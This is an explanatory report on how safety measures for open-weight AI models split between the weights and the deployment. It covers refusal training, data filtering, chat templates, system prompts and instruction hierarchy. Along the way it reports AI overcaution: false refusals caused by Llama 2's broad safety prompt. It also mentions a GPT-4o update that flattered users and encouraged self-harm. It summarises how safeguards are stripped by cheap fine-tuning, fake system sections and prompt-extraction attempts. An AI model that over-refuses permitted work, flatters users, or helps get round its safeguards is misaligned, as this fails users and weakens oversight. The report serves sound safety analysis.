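# How safety work is divided between model weights and deployment context in open-weight AI releases

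## What is released with the weights and what stays with the provider

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of them, and they determine how it responds to any text. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight families. The company behind a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and outsiders send requests to the model over the internet.

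Open-weight models are now widely used. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that they handled 73% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies, in the week of 9 November 2026, up from 31% in the first week of December 2025. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and its customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. Open-weight models are also fairly close to closed models in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before that date.

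The model developer trains the model and publishes its weights. A deployer runs the model, or builds a product on it, for itself or for others. An end user uses a deployer's product and does not control its settings. In a closed service such as ChatGPT, one company is both developer and deployer. Even when another firm builds a product on a closed model, each request goes through an interface that the model's provider controls. Publishing the weights separates the two roles, and the safety measures along with them. A weight-level safeguard is a protection that training produces, so every unmodified copy of the weights has it. A deployment-level safeguard is one that somebody adds around the model when they run it.

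### From training to a product

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information and will continue almost any text.

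Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer might train the model on requests for weapon instructions paired with polite refusals, along with harmless requests that sound alarming paired with ordinary answers, so that it does not learn to refuse too much. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the refusal behavior.

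Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model* from the *system* built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are part of the system. An open-weight release includes the model but not the developer's own system.

### One request by two routes

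A parent, a hotel's head of housekeeping, or someone who wants to hurt a flatmate might ask a model which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed.

A request to a hosted chat service goes through roughly six steps, though the details vary by service. First, the provider checks which account sent the message. It perhaps also knows whose payment card is linked to the account, and it may already have banned the account for earlier abuse. Next, an input filter, often a small separate model, scores the message against the provider's policy and can block it. If the message passes, the service puts a system prompt in front of it, with standing instructions about the product's purpose, its tone and the subjects to avoid. The model then processes the instructions and the question together and generates a reply. Refusal training takes effect at this step, and the reply may be an answer,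 an answer with a warning, or a refusal. An output filter scores the reply before it reaches the screen. Finally, the provider logs the activity. Staff can use the records to notice patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one account trying fifty wordings of the same question in an evening, and to find where the filters need repair.

When someone downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and runs it at home, the weights still include the refusal training, so the model may still refuse a request. The largest models need specialised hardware, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that others are small enough for a personal device. Some developers ask people to accept a licence before the download starts, but after that there is no account for anyone to check or ban. No filter checks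 the input or output, and the user can write any system prompt or leave it blank. If the software keeps a log, it stays on the user's own disk.

Only one of the six steps still applies after the weights are released, because the provider no longer controls access to the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on that control, and nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Some developers publish a filter alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

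Much open-weight use follows neither route exactly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on one's own hardware; self-hosting, which also covers renting cloud machines; and managed hosting, where another organisation runs the infrastructure. All the OpenRouter traffic above reached a model through some company's servers. A bank that rents machines and runs Kimi for its staff can rebuild all six steps with its own logins, filters and logs, and a hosting company can do the same for its customers. That decision now rests with the bank or hosting company, and the model developer cannot require any of the steps or see whether they are in place.

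### What is in the download

A release is usually a folder of files and a web page. Anyone with a copy can change nearly all of it, though some items take much more effort than others.

| Item | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's responses | Anyone with a copy, by further training or direct editing; the largest models need serious hardware |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes | Anyone with a copy, though a careless change breaks the model, because the weights depend on it |
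| Chat template | Turns messages into the exact text the model reads, with role markers and any default system prompt | Anyone with a copy and a text editor |
| Model card | Describes the model's purpose, training, test results and limits | The developer, for the original; whoever republishes a modified version writes their own |
| Licence | Sets the legal terms of use | Only the rights holder; a deployer can break the terms but not rewrite them |
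| Guard model (sometimes) | A separate classifier that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed under a policy | The deployer, who can adjust it, replace it or never install it |

Open releases usually leave out the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of the data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Most of these models are therefore better called "open-weight" than "open source". Without that account, a deployer can't look up whether the developer removed, say, material on nerve agents before training, and has to trust the model card or test the model.

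Most people have neither the skill nor the hardware to retrain a large model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, sorts the people who might misuse a release by what they can do. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model, and the best-resourced groups have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. But a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download as easily as the original. For a popular model, then, whether anyone has shared a version without a safeguard matters more than how many people are able to remove it.

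### Release cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

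Two measures can slow the spread of an open-weight model after release, though neither recalls existing copies. Hosting sites can take the model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes another option, which is to replace the withdrawn model with a safer one so that people have less reason to keep the old one. Fixes to an open-weight model likewise reach only the deployers who choose to install them, whereas the provider of a closed service can repair it for everybody at once.

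Permanence is also one reason deployers choose open weights. A hospital that has tested one version of a model can keep running that version for years, and no provider can change it or switch it off. For the same reason, a provider cannot revoke a malicious user's copy.

A developer cannot take back weights once they are released, but it can take the earlier steps slowly and still decide against release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave wider access through its own interface, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

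### Four situations

Whether a missing filter matters depends largely on who runs the model and who is typing. Four situations recur in the evidence, and an imaginary company that sells cleaning supplies and deploys an assistant on its website can illustrate all of them.

When an honest company deploys an assistant to ordinary customers, the company wants it to behave well and the customers want help, so the failures are mistakes. The assistant might suggest mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, or it might refuse to tell a worried customer which bottles to keep apart. The second mistake is a false refusal, which means declining a request that was safe to answer. Nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so even modest ones can help, whether they are in the weights or in the deployment.

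An honest deployer may have a hostile user, such as someone who asks the company's chatbot for instructions to gas a room. This user controls only the messages, while the company controls the weights, the system prompt and any filters. If the company has built safeguards, the user's position is similar to that of someone attacking a hosted service.

A careless deployer downloads the model and connects it to its website without writing a system prompt or installing a filter, and never hears about the corrected version published in the spring. It may also weaken the model's safety training without meaning to. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect, so a company that trains the assistant on its old support tickets and does not test it again may be running a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

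A deployer who intends harm can delete the system prompt, leave out the guard model and retrain the weights. Deployment-level safeguards therefore do nothing against them. Weight-level safeguards help only to the extent that they are hard to remove, and the UK AI Security Institute describes refusal training as often easily reversible for anyone who has the weights.

Someone who runs a model alone on a laptop is both the deployer and the end user, and which description fits them depends on how careful they are and what they intend.

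Much of the disagreement about open-weight safety comes from writers having different situations in mind. Tse and colleagues write that once weights are public, "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". This is nearly right about what a developer can enforce, though their own framework also counts the removal of hazardous material before pre-training, which is at least as durable. The claim suits their subject, which is mainly catastrophic misuse of the most capable models. It is too strong for the cleaning company, because an honest deployer can install a filter and has every reason to leave it running. The UK AI Security Institute says that safeguards shipped alongside a model, although anyone can switch them off, still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give companies components to build into their products.

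The developer has to choose which safeguards to train into the weights before knowing who will download the model. These safeguards reach every unmodified copy, even when the deployer is careless, but the developer can't tailor them to each setting. The same weights may end up in a homework app for ten-year-olds and on a poison-control line. Deployers know what their product is for, so they can add safeguards that fit it exactly, but those safeguards exist only if the deployer installs and keeps them. If the developer trains the model to be cautious enough for the homework app, the toxicologist on the poison-control line gets refusals. If it trains the model to answer the toxicologist, the children's protection depends on whoever built the app.

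## Safety trained into the weights

Developers have two main ways to put safety into a model's weights. They can train the model to decline harmful requests, or they can filter dangerous material out of the text it learns from. Refusal training happens late in training, needs few examples and leaves the model's knowledge in place. Filtering has to happen before pre-training. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch to fix it.

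### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed into a much larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Training adjusts the weights to make each target answer more probable. For a request x and a target answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it reduces −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. The same formula applies to refusals and helpful answers. Training doesn't require many refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

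The formula does not represent why a request is harmful. The model has to learn the boundary between harmful and safe requests from the examples, and false refusals arise when it learns the wrong one. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusals in training data into the statement that declines and the explanation of why, and finds that the statement is a cause of false refusals. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer safe requests and rarely became less safe.

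Other methods train on written-out reasoning that leads to the decision to answer or refuse, or on pairs of replies with one marked as better. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared both with plain supervised fine-tuning on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and examined how each model computed its refusals internally. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, came with no loss of general ability and could be corrected with small edits, but no method met all three criteria.

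### Refusal varies with the subject

A deployer who relies on refusal training needs to know what the model will refuse. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, using no system prompt so that the results would reflect training alone. The study used twenty scenarios in each of seven areas of wrongdoing. Each scenario had two forms, one asking the model to analyse a harm and the other asking for help committing it. Each model received each form three times, for a total of 4,200 exchanges. An AI judge graded the replies, and Bugaud counted a request for help as successful if the reply scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmful guidance.

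| Area | Requests for help that succeeded | Range across sub-topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 3.3% to 46.7% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0% to 38.3% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.3% to 66.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 3.3% to 46.7% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 0% to 84.4% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 36.7% to 86.7% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 73.3% to 93.3% |

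The labour scenarios show the problem for a deployer most clearly. The models never helped to exploit migrant workers, but they helped with staff surveillance 84.4% of the time. If a company building an assistant for personnel managers tested only a few prompts about forced labour before launch, it would see every one refused and learn nothing about how the model handles requests its users are more likely to make, such as those for help with surveillance.

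Choosing a more cautious model solves only part of the problem. The subject area accounted for 36% of the variation in the results, the particular scenario for 26%, and the choice of model for 15%. Llama 3.3, the most cautious of the five models, had an average compliance rate of 16%. It refused every request about environmental crime but complied with 51.7% of those about surveillance. Mistral Nemo, the most compliant, helped with every surveillance request and 26.7% of those about trafficking.

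Some of the spread comes from the study's design. Bugaud chose areas that differ in how fully US criminal law covers them, and the four with dedicated criminal statutes have the lowest rates. People could also reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse to design a workplace monitoring system. No human checked the grades, although a second AI judge agreed with the first on about 95% of a sample. If only scores of 4 or 5 count, trafficking drops to 1.7% and surveillance to 56.7%, so most of the help with trafficking was limited. Scientific fraud and surveillance have the highest rates under either threshold. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

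Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot tool, which adds its own instructions and may add filters. The closed models complied far less often, but their average compliance was again highest for scientific fraud (16.4%) and surveillance (9.4%). Uneven refusal is therefore not limited to open-weight models. The comparison can't separate the effect of better training from that of the surrounding product.

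### What refusal training leaves behind

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the explanation. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured what models could do before and after their safeguards against answering such requests were removed. They tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

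Dombrowski and colleagues tested models with and without safeguards, taking two measurements each time. The first was accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The second was the share of openly harmful requests that the model complied with. They multiplied the two to get a score they call "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

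Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. On the biology questions, it ranged from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusal training. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The combined score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so a model with 85% accuracy that complies with 4% of harmful requests scores 0.034. At 95% compliance it scores 0.81, while a model with 55% accuracy and the same compliance scores 0.52. The gap between scores with and without safeguards therefore widened with size in both families, because the larger models had more knowledge that became available once the refusals were removed.

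The measure is rough. The test offers four options per question, so a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing. A model might also do worse on real questions about weapons than on the harmless substitutes, in which case the score overstates the danger. The trend is still clear, though. With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tests only the finished model will see scores stay flat while the underlying capability grows.

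The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with harmful biology requests much more often than the rest of its family, even though it was the most cautious of the five models in Bugaud's study. A deployer who had read only one of the two studies would have misjudged the model.

### Training meant to survive tampering

Refusal training is easy to undo, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. Unlearning methods try to suppress the hazardous knowledge itself, for example by scrambling the model's internal activity on hazardous topics while keeping it steady on harmless text. Other methods simulate tampering during training to teach the model to stay safe when someone modifies its weights.

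These methods have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outside teams tested such defences, the best lasted several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

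*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B hardened in different ways. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering, some accidental and some malicious. Every model had at least one test in which its harmfulness score rose above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while its general ability stayed within 10% of the original. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built to survive fine-tuning were also weak against changes that need no training.

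Developers appear to make little use of tamper-resistant training, or at least they don't write about it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found no mention of it. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning. For six of the ten families, developers reported some curation of training data for safety, though a few of those descriptions concern later training and include little about pre-training.

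### Leaving the knowledge out

Because knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, developers can try to keep it out during training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some on the full data and some on filtered versions.

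The filter had two stages. The team used a language model to draw up a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked whether the rest were about the unwanted subject or only shared its vocabulary. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped this second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

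On the standard multiple-choice test of threat-related biology, someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format that presents the options to the model separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to drop.

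The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Retraining on ordinary text quickly undid those other defences but had no effect on the filtered models. This matters most for careless deployers, because fine-tuning on ordinary text such as old support tickets may weaken a model's refusals but won't teach it virology.

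Filtering training data doesn't help when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding one of the post-training defences blocked these answers, but the protection failed after the team retrained the model. A model with a search tool could find such information itself, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read it without a model's help. How much the model adds probably depends on how well it can search a field it knows nothing about. Human experts find things that novices miss, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

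Data filtering also suits some harms better than others. It suits knowledge of how to modify a virus, which comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find. It is less suited to rudeness or a willingness to go along with bad requests, because neither depends on rare facts. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful replies than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has done poorly on niche scientific topics, and that nobody knows how well it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

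### How long the ignorance lasts

Ten thousand steps is inexpensive to run, though it is a lot by the standards of earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* at under $100, if suitable training text is already available.

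The threat-related documents in *Deep Ignorance* are a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons material, and they came from a research project that spent over $200,000 building its datasets and tests. Someone who wanted to teach a model real weapons work would have to find or write the material. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle, but they did not measure it.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied data filtering in protein language models, where the removed data is easy to obtain. These models learn from protein sequences the way chat models learn from sentences, and biologists usually release them with open weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but about as good at the rest, and the effect grew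 with model size. Training on the missing sequences, which are in public databases, restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took no more than about $80 of computing.

Researchers also dispute why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report new tests of the published models and argue that missing information does not by itself explain the difference in resistance or guarantee that a model will relearn slowly. If they are right, a developer can't infer durability from the quality of the filter and has to test for it directly.

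Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to strengthen filtering by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A history of a medieval city could then keep its chapters on trade and lose a paragraph on the treatment of plague. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it to measure. An unfiltered model could reach the same poor grasp of medical text as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

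Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a topic filtered out of its training data. After refusal training, the model trained with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. *Deep Ignorance* filtered whole documents but did not train its models as chat assistants, so it could not have detected this side effect.

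In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second method during pre-training. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at every fiftieth step to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 2 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, over twenty times the roughly 100,000 needed after filtering alone. That is still only about the length of twenty novels. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, a neighbouring subject, but lost almost no general ability.

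Filtering has held up better than anything developers add after pre-training, but someone with the right data and some skill can still reverse it with few resources. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers rate data curation as one of the two most important techniques they surveyed, which seems fair given how weak the alternatives are. However, all of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading open-weight releases, and there is little evidence from widely used models. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, and they complain that developers seldom disclose in model cards how much data they removed.

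Filtering can also hinder honest users, such as a hospital research group that needs virology knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censors, argues that filtering also lets a developer suppress any information it considers unwanted. Someone who tampers with public datasets could do the same to other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### What the weights can and cannot carry

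Training can give every copy of a model a broad default, such as declining to help with weapons, and it can leave out a body of knowledge, but it cannot make either depend on who is asking. A virologist and a person planning an attack may type the same question, and the model receives only the text. If the virologist adds a job title and a good reason, the attacker can type the same things.

Developers also can't train a filtered model to make very fine distinctions within the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who has filtered out both would struggle to teach the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

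Some methods try to avoid this problem by building access controls into the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that keeps hazardous knowledge but reveals it only when its reply starts with a special marker. The serving software inserts the marker, and the model refuses if a user pastes it into a message. In a hosted service, the provider can decide which customers get the fuller answers. With open weights, whoever runs the model also controls the serving software, so the restriction works only if they enforce it. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines the hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can remove. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted users through its own service.

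Filtered models readily use whatever appears in the prompt, a weakness that can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed service could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive documents and open the library only to trusted users. A biosecurity laboratory could do the same with an open-weight model on its own servers, but it would have to check the users itself because the weights cannot.

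## How a system prompt reaches the model and when the model follows it

Deployers usually tell a model about their product in a system prompt, which anyone can write in minutes without retraining the model. The prompt has no effect if it never reaches the model, and when it does, its effect depends on how the model learned to respond to system prompts.

### From messages to one string

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a short script that comes with the model, called the chat template, joins the messages and marks where each one begins and ends.

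Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 gives an example with a system message about being a helpful assistant and a user's question about the capital of France. The finished string begins with a marker for the start of the text, followed by a header with the word "system", two lines giving the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date, the system message, and a marker that ends the turn. The user's question follows between similar markers. The string ends with a header for the assistant, and the model writes its reply after that header.

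The markers matter because the model saw them throughout post-training. Each model family has its own, and according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. Some templates barely distinguish the system message. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that the published template for DeepSeek R1 put the system message at the front of the conversation with no marker. Software also has to stop users from adding their own markers. Meta's first scripts for Llama 2 joined the parts of the prompt so simply that a user's message could include a fake system section.

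### When the deployer writes no system message

Some templates leave out the system section if the deployer supplies nothing, and others insert a default. Even a trivial default, like the dates in Meta's example, changes what the model reads. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin, a user of one of Meta's models, complained that a template update had started adding those dates to every conversation. After the update, the same messages produced a different string, though the user had not asked for any change.

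Other templates add no system prompt of their own. *Update chat template*, by pcuenq, changed the template for a Llama 3.2 vision model so that a system prompt appears only if the user supplies one. A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the company recommended against using a system prompt with the 3.2 models unless the prompt specified tools.

Users of a hosted model have less control over the system prompt. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison found that GPT-5 received a hidden system prompt through OpenAI's interface, and that a custom prompt did not override it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read the template and change or delete the default prompt.

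### How a default prompt gets lost

A default system prompt can be lost by accident because it is stored in the model's chat template, not in the weights. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains that its software keeps this template with the tokenizer. People often convert a model's weights to another file format to run it on cheaper hardware or in different software. They also have to carry the template over, and the new software has to use it. If either step fails, the model still loads and answers, but without the default prompt.

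With Llama 2, the same prompt appeared in several places. Meta's example code inserted a default safety prompt. Hugging Face's software also had a switch for a default prompt, and Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* shows how to turn it off with one line of code, so that the model's input starts with the user's turn. People who published converted copies of the model pasted the prompt into their own instructions. One such page gave it in a format that did not match Meta's, and clayp proposed a correction in *Update the prompt template to match the Meta provided Llama 2 prompt*. The same contributor later proposed removing the safety message from the instructions, in *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template*. Anyone who copied that revised example would have run the same weights without the message.

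Putting the default system prompt in the chat template is somewhat safer than leaving it in the instructions for users. In *Add Default System Prompt*, abrooks9944 made this change for a vision model so that users no longer had to paste the prompt themselves. The default still protects only people whose software reads the template.

### The safety prompts of 2023

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default prompt that asked for safe, respectful and honest answers and listed kinds of content to avoid, such as racist or illegal material. The prompt also asked the model to explain when a question made no sense. Meta claimed that false refusals were exceedingly rare, but the commentary *llama we doing this again* disputed this. Users reported false refusals, and by August Meta was recommending that people remove the prompt as the default setting. Meta cited overly broad instructions to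 be cautious as one example of what causes false refusals. It kept the prompt as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment.

By the time of Llama 4, Meta's suggested prompt had nearly the opposite purpose. According to *Suggested System Prompt*, a page that reproduces the guidance, a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The suggested text describes a friendly conversation partner who notices when someone only wants to chat or vent. Meta presents it as a template for deployers to adapt.

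The French developer Mistral made its safety prompt optional from the start. The prompt is four sentences long and begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." *Mistral 7B*, the company's paper on its first model, presents the prompt as a way to trade some usefulness for stricter behaviour. Customers of Mistral's hosted service could add it by setting one option in a request. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* page reports that, with the prompt, its models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts but still explained how to kill a Linux process, which sounds violent but only means stopping a program. Mistral doesn't give the size of the set or the results without the prompt, so the page doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

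Mistral has since deprecated the option, and its *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends custom guardrails instead. These are moderation rules that a customer declares in each request to Mistral's service. They give the customer finer control but run on Mistral's servers. A deployer running Mistral's weights on its own machines could copy the four sentences but would have to build a substitute for the guardrails.

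### Why the model obeys at all

No part of the software enforces a system prompt. In the training formula given earlier, the model learned the probability of each token given a request x. In a deployed product, x is the whole string, including the system message, the user's message and the markers. The model gives the system message priority only to the extent that training made it do so, and Mu and colleagues describe this precedence as "not directly programmed but learned". A base model that had never seen the markers would have no learned tendency to treat the text after the word "system" as an order.

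Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which message to follow when messages conflict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training the company's open-weight models on examples of conflicts between messages with different roles, so that they follow the message with the higher role. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. "Developer" here means the deployer, who builds a product on the model. A company that hosts gpt-oss can put its own rules in the system message, and its customers can write developer messages that rank below them.

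Mu and colleagues published a recipe that anyone can use to train a model to follow system prompts better. They gathered 1,850 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and from HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. For each prompt, they had a model write roughly five user messages that respected it and five that conflicted with it. For example, one prompt describes Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may answer only in quacks and gestures, and a conflicting message commands him to speak English and reveal his true identity. They trained models on good replies, then on pairs of good and bad replies to the same message. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used, though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on its own instruction hierarchy. A deployer with some training skill can therefore improve how well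 an open-weight model follows system prompts without waiting for the developer.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, which usually follows the user when the user and the system message conflict. The model's internal activity showed which one it would follow. Adjusting that activity, with the prompt unchanged, raised how often the model followed the system message in these conflicts from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered one model and four conflicts about matters such as formatting and style, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

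A system prompt is therefore a deployment-level safeguard that works only if the model's weights dispose it to follow the prompt. Suppose refusal training alone stops 90% of harmful requests and a system prompt alone would stop 90%. If the two failed independently, only 1% would get past both. But both depend on the same weights, so a message that defeats one may well defeat the other. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's obedience to the system prompt along with its refusals, and the deployer couldn't tell by looking at the prompt, which would be unchanged.

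The training works equally well for instructions that reduce safety, so a model that has learned to reliably obey a children's tutor prompt has also learned to obey a system prompt that tells it to answer everything. OpenAI warns in the model card that custom developer messages could let people circumvent the guardrails in gpt-oss if the hosting company doesn't handle them properly. The hierarchy helps the hosting company prevent this, because its system message outranks its customers' developer messages. It doesn't help when one person runs the model alone and writes the messages at every level.

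### How often models comply

Open-weight models did badly in the first large comparison, *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system instruction is to list the verbs in a passage and the user's instruction is to translate it into Spanish. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes combined the two by listing the verbs in Spanish. The team also gave each model the main instructions in a single message with no conflict, to separate obedience from general ability.

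Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3% when instructions didn't conflict and 14.0% when they did. Qwen 2 72B, the best open-weight model, fell from 87.6% to 47.8%, and GPT-4o from 91.9% to 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to prioritize the system message. Llama's score rose only to 17.1%, and GPT-4o did worse on most groups of tasks. If a model hasn't learned which instructions take priority, a deployer can't fix that by explaining the order in the prompt.

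OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss, published later in 2025, show a smaller gap. The company compared the two open-weight models with o4-mini, which it offered only through its services. Each figure is the share of attempts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

| What the user tries to do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
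| Force the words "access granted" | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Obtain a phrase the system message forbids | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Obtain a phrase the developer message forbids | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
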